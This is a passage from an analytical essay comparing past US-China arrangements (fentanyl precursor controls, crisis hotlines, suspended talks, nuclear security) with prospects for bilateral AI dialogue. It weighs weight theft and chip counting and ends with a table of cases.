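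China suspended cooperation with the United States on drug control in August 2022 and resumed it after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. As part of the deal to resume it, the United States removed a Chinese police laboratory from its trade blacklist. China restricted three more chemicals used to make drugs the following year.

Trump then used stronger pressure, imposing 20% tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl in early 2025. He halved them that November after Xi agreed to do more. The same month, China announced new controls on exports of 13 chemicals to North America. Supporters of pressure can fairly claim that the tariffs helped, but China had also acted in 2018 and 2023, when it was getting something it wanted from Washington.

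American officials can read China's list of controlled chemicals and test the drugs they seize, but they can't easily see whether Chinese police inspect factories or prosecute sellers. American deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs fell by about a third in 2024, but better treatment and changes in drug use may explain much of the drop, so it is a poor measure of Chinese compliance.

China only partly shared the American fear of fentanyl, because it does not have a large fentanyl problem and regards American demand as the main cause. AI gives the Chinese government a stronger reason to act, since a gang with a capable model could attack Chinese banks. China would also have far fewer companies to supervise than it does in the chemical trade. But a trafficker needs a new shipment for every batch of drugs, which gives police many chances to intervene, while a criminal needs to download a model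 only once.

### Unanswered calls and suspended talks

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. US officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts in the first hours but got no answer, although the two countries had agreed on a hotline between their leaders three years earlier.

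The United States and China had also signed an agreement in 1998 to consult on safety at sea. It neither prevented the collision nor resolved the dispute that followed, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*. They discussed the collision under that agreement in September and December, but only months after the crew had returned home.

The same thing happened on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

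Chinese officials had working lines on both occasions and chose not to use them. In 2001 they may have needed time to agree on a position. They also objected to the American surveillance flights themselves, so they had less interest than the Soviet Navy in making close encounters safer. An AI incident could be different if both countries were victims. But if Chinese officials thought an American system was attacking them, or feared blame for a Chinese system, they might again stay silent until the leadership had decided what to say.

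China has also stopped talks in protest over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Pelosi visited the island, it cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact, including the yearly talks on safety at sea and cooperation on crime, drugs and climate change. Talks on nuclear arms control had held only one round, in November 2023, when China suspended them in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue lapsed in the same period.

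These suspensions were meant to punish the United States, and they are good evidence for those who doubt that a dialogue with China will survive a crisis. The American commander who wanted to postpone the 1980 naval review had a similar impulse, but a lawyer could point to an agreement that required the meeting. The September text on the AI dialogue requires only one further exchange.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

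A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Producing it takes large plants that inspectors can visit, and any that goes missing leaves a gap in the accounts. But a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives and leave the original in place, so a count would show nothing missing.

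The Jeremiah panel found that China had stolen information about an American warhead, but it saw no sign at the time that the theft had improved the weapons China had deployed. China still had to turn the information into a weapon, whereas stolen model weights can be used without that kind of work.

The hotline connected leaders who controlled their own missiles, and the naval agreement bound officers who obeyed orders. Companies hold the leading AI models, however, so a president using a hotline to discuss a failing model may know less about it than an engineer who is not allowed to talk about it.

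The US and China also have less time to reach an agreement on AI. The naval agreement took four years from proposal to signature, and negotiators spent about as long on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Open-weight models now match the hacking skills of earlier closed models within months.

Supporters of limits on AI development answer that chips, unlike model weights, are scarce and can be counted. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that train frontier models are large and use a lot of electricity. They argue that governments should treat these data centres much as they treat uranium enrichment plants, and could register the chips, track sales and inspect the largest sites.

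Counting chips would give inspectors a place to start if the two governments wanted to limit how fast companies train new models. Inspectors would still have to find smuggled chips and work out what each data centre was doing.

Counting chips would do much less to keep existing models from criminals than to control the development of new ones, because criminals need only enough chips to run a copy. The nuclear comparison therefore supports people who want to control development more than it supports Bessent.

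### The cases side by side

| Case | Was the threat shared? | Was there pressure? | Could each side see compliance? | Did it last? | Whose argument it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, accidental war | No penalties | Yes | Yes, for decades | Narrow talks |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Little | Yes, at each encounter | Yes, for about 50 years | Narrow talks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers' group | Yes | Mostly on other countries | Mostly, through inspections | Yes, with some failures | A wider agenda |
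| Weapon locks, early 1960s | Yes | No | Hardly | A single exchange of ideas | Narrow talks |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | No | Strong | Partly | About three years | Pressure alongside talks |
| Nuclear security in China | Increasingly | Little | At civilian sites | Official work broke off twice, but the centre remains | Narrow talks |
| Fentanyl precursors | Partly | Strong at times | Rules yes, enforcement poorly | On and off | Pressure alongside talks |
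| Unanswered calls, 2001 and 2023 | No | Each followed a confrontation | Yes, nobody answered | The lines failed when needed | Sceptics of talks |
| Talks suspended in 2022 and 2024 | In part | China applied it | Yes, meetings stopped | No | Sceptics of talks |

The arrangements that lasted longest dealt with a danger both sides recognised, and each side could usually see what the other was doing. That favours narrow talks, but all of those arrangements were between Washington and Moscow, so they may have lasted as much because of the countries involved as because of the subjects. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war before they agreed on the hotline. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable scare, and until they do, Chinese leaders may value a reliable line less.

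American pressure worked best when the United States asked for a specific step and offered relief in return, as it did over hacking in 2015 and fentanyl in 2025. Neither case supports pressure without an offer. The hacking case also gives some support to the Chinese complaint that restrictions hurt cooperation, because the hacking promise broke down as the wider relationship worsened.

The record is less encouraging about US domestic politics. The laboratory programme ended after about five years because of a congressional report, despite an expert panel's warning about what the country would lose. If investigators found that a Chinese delegate to the AI talks had been involved in stealing a model, American officials might find it just as hard to defend the meetings, even if both countries were learning something useful from them.
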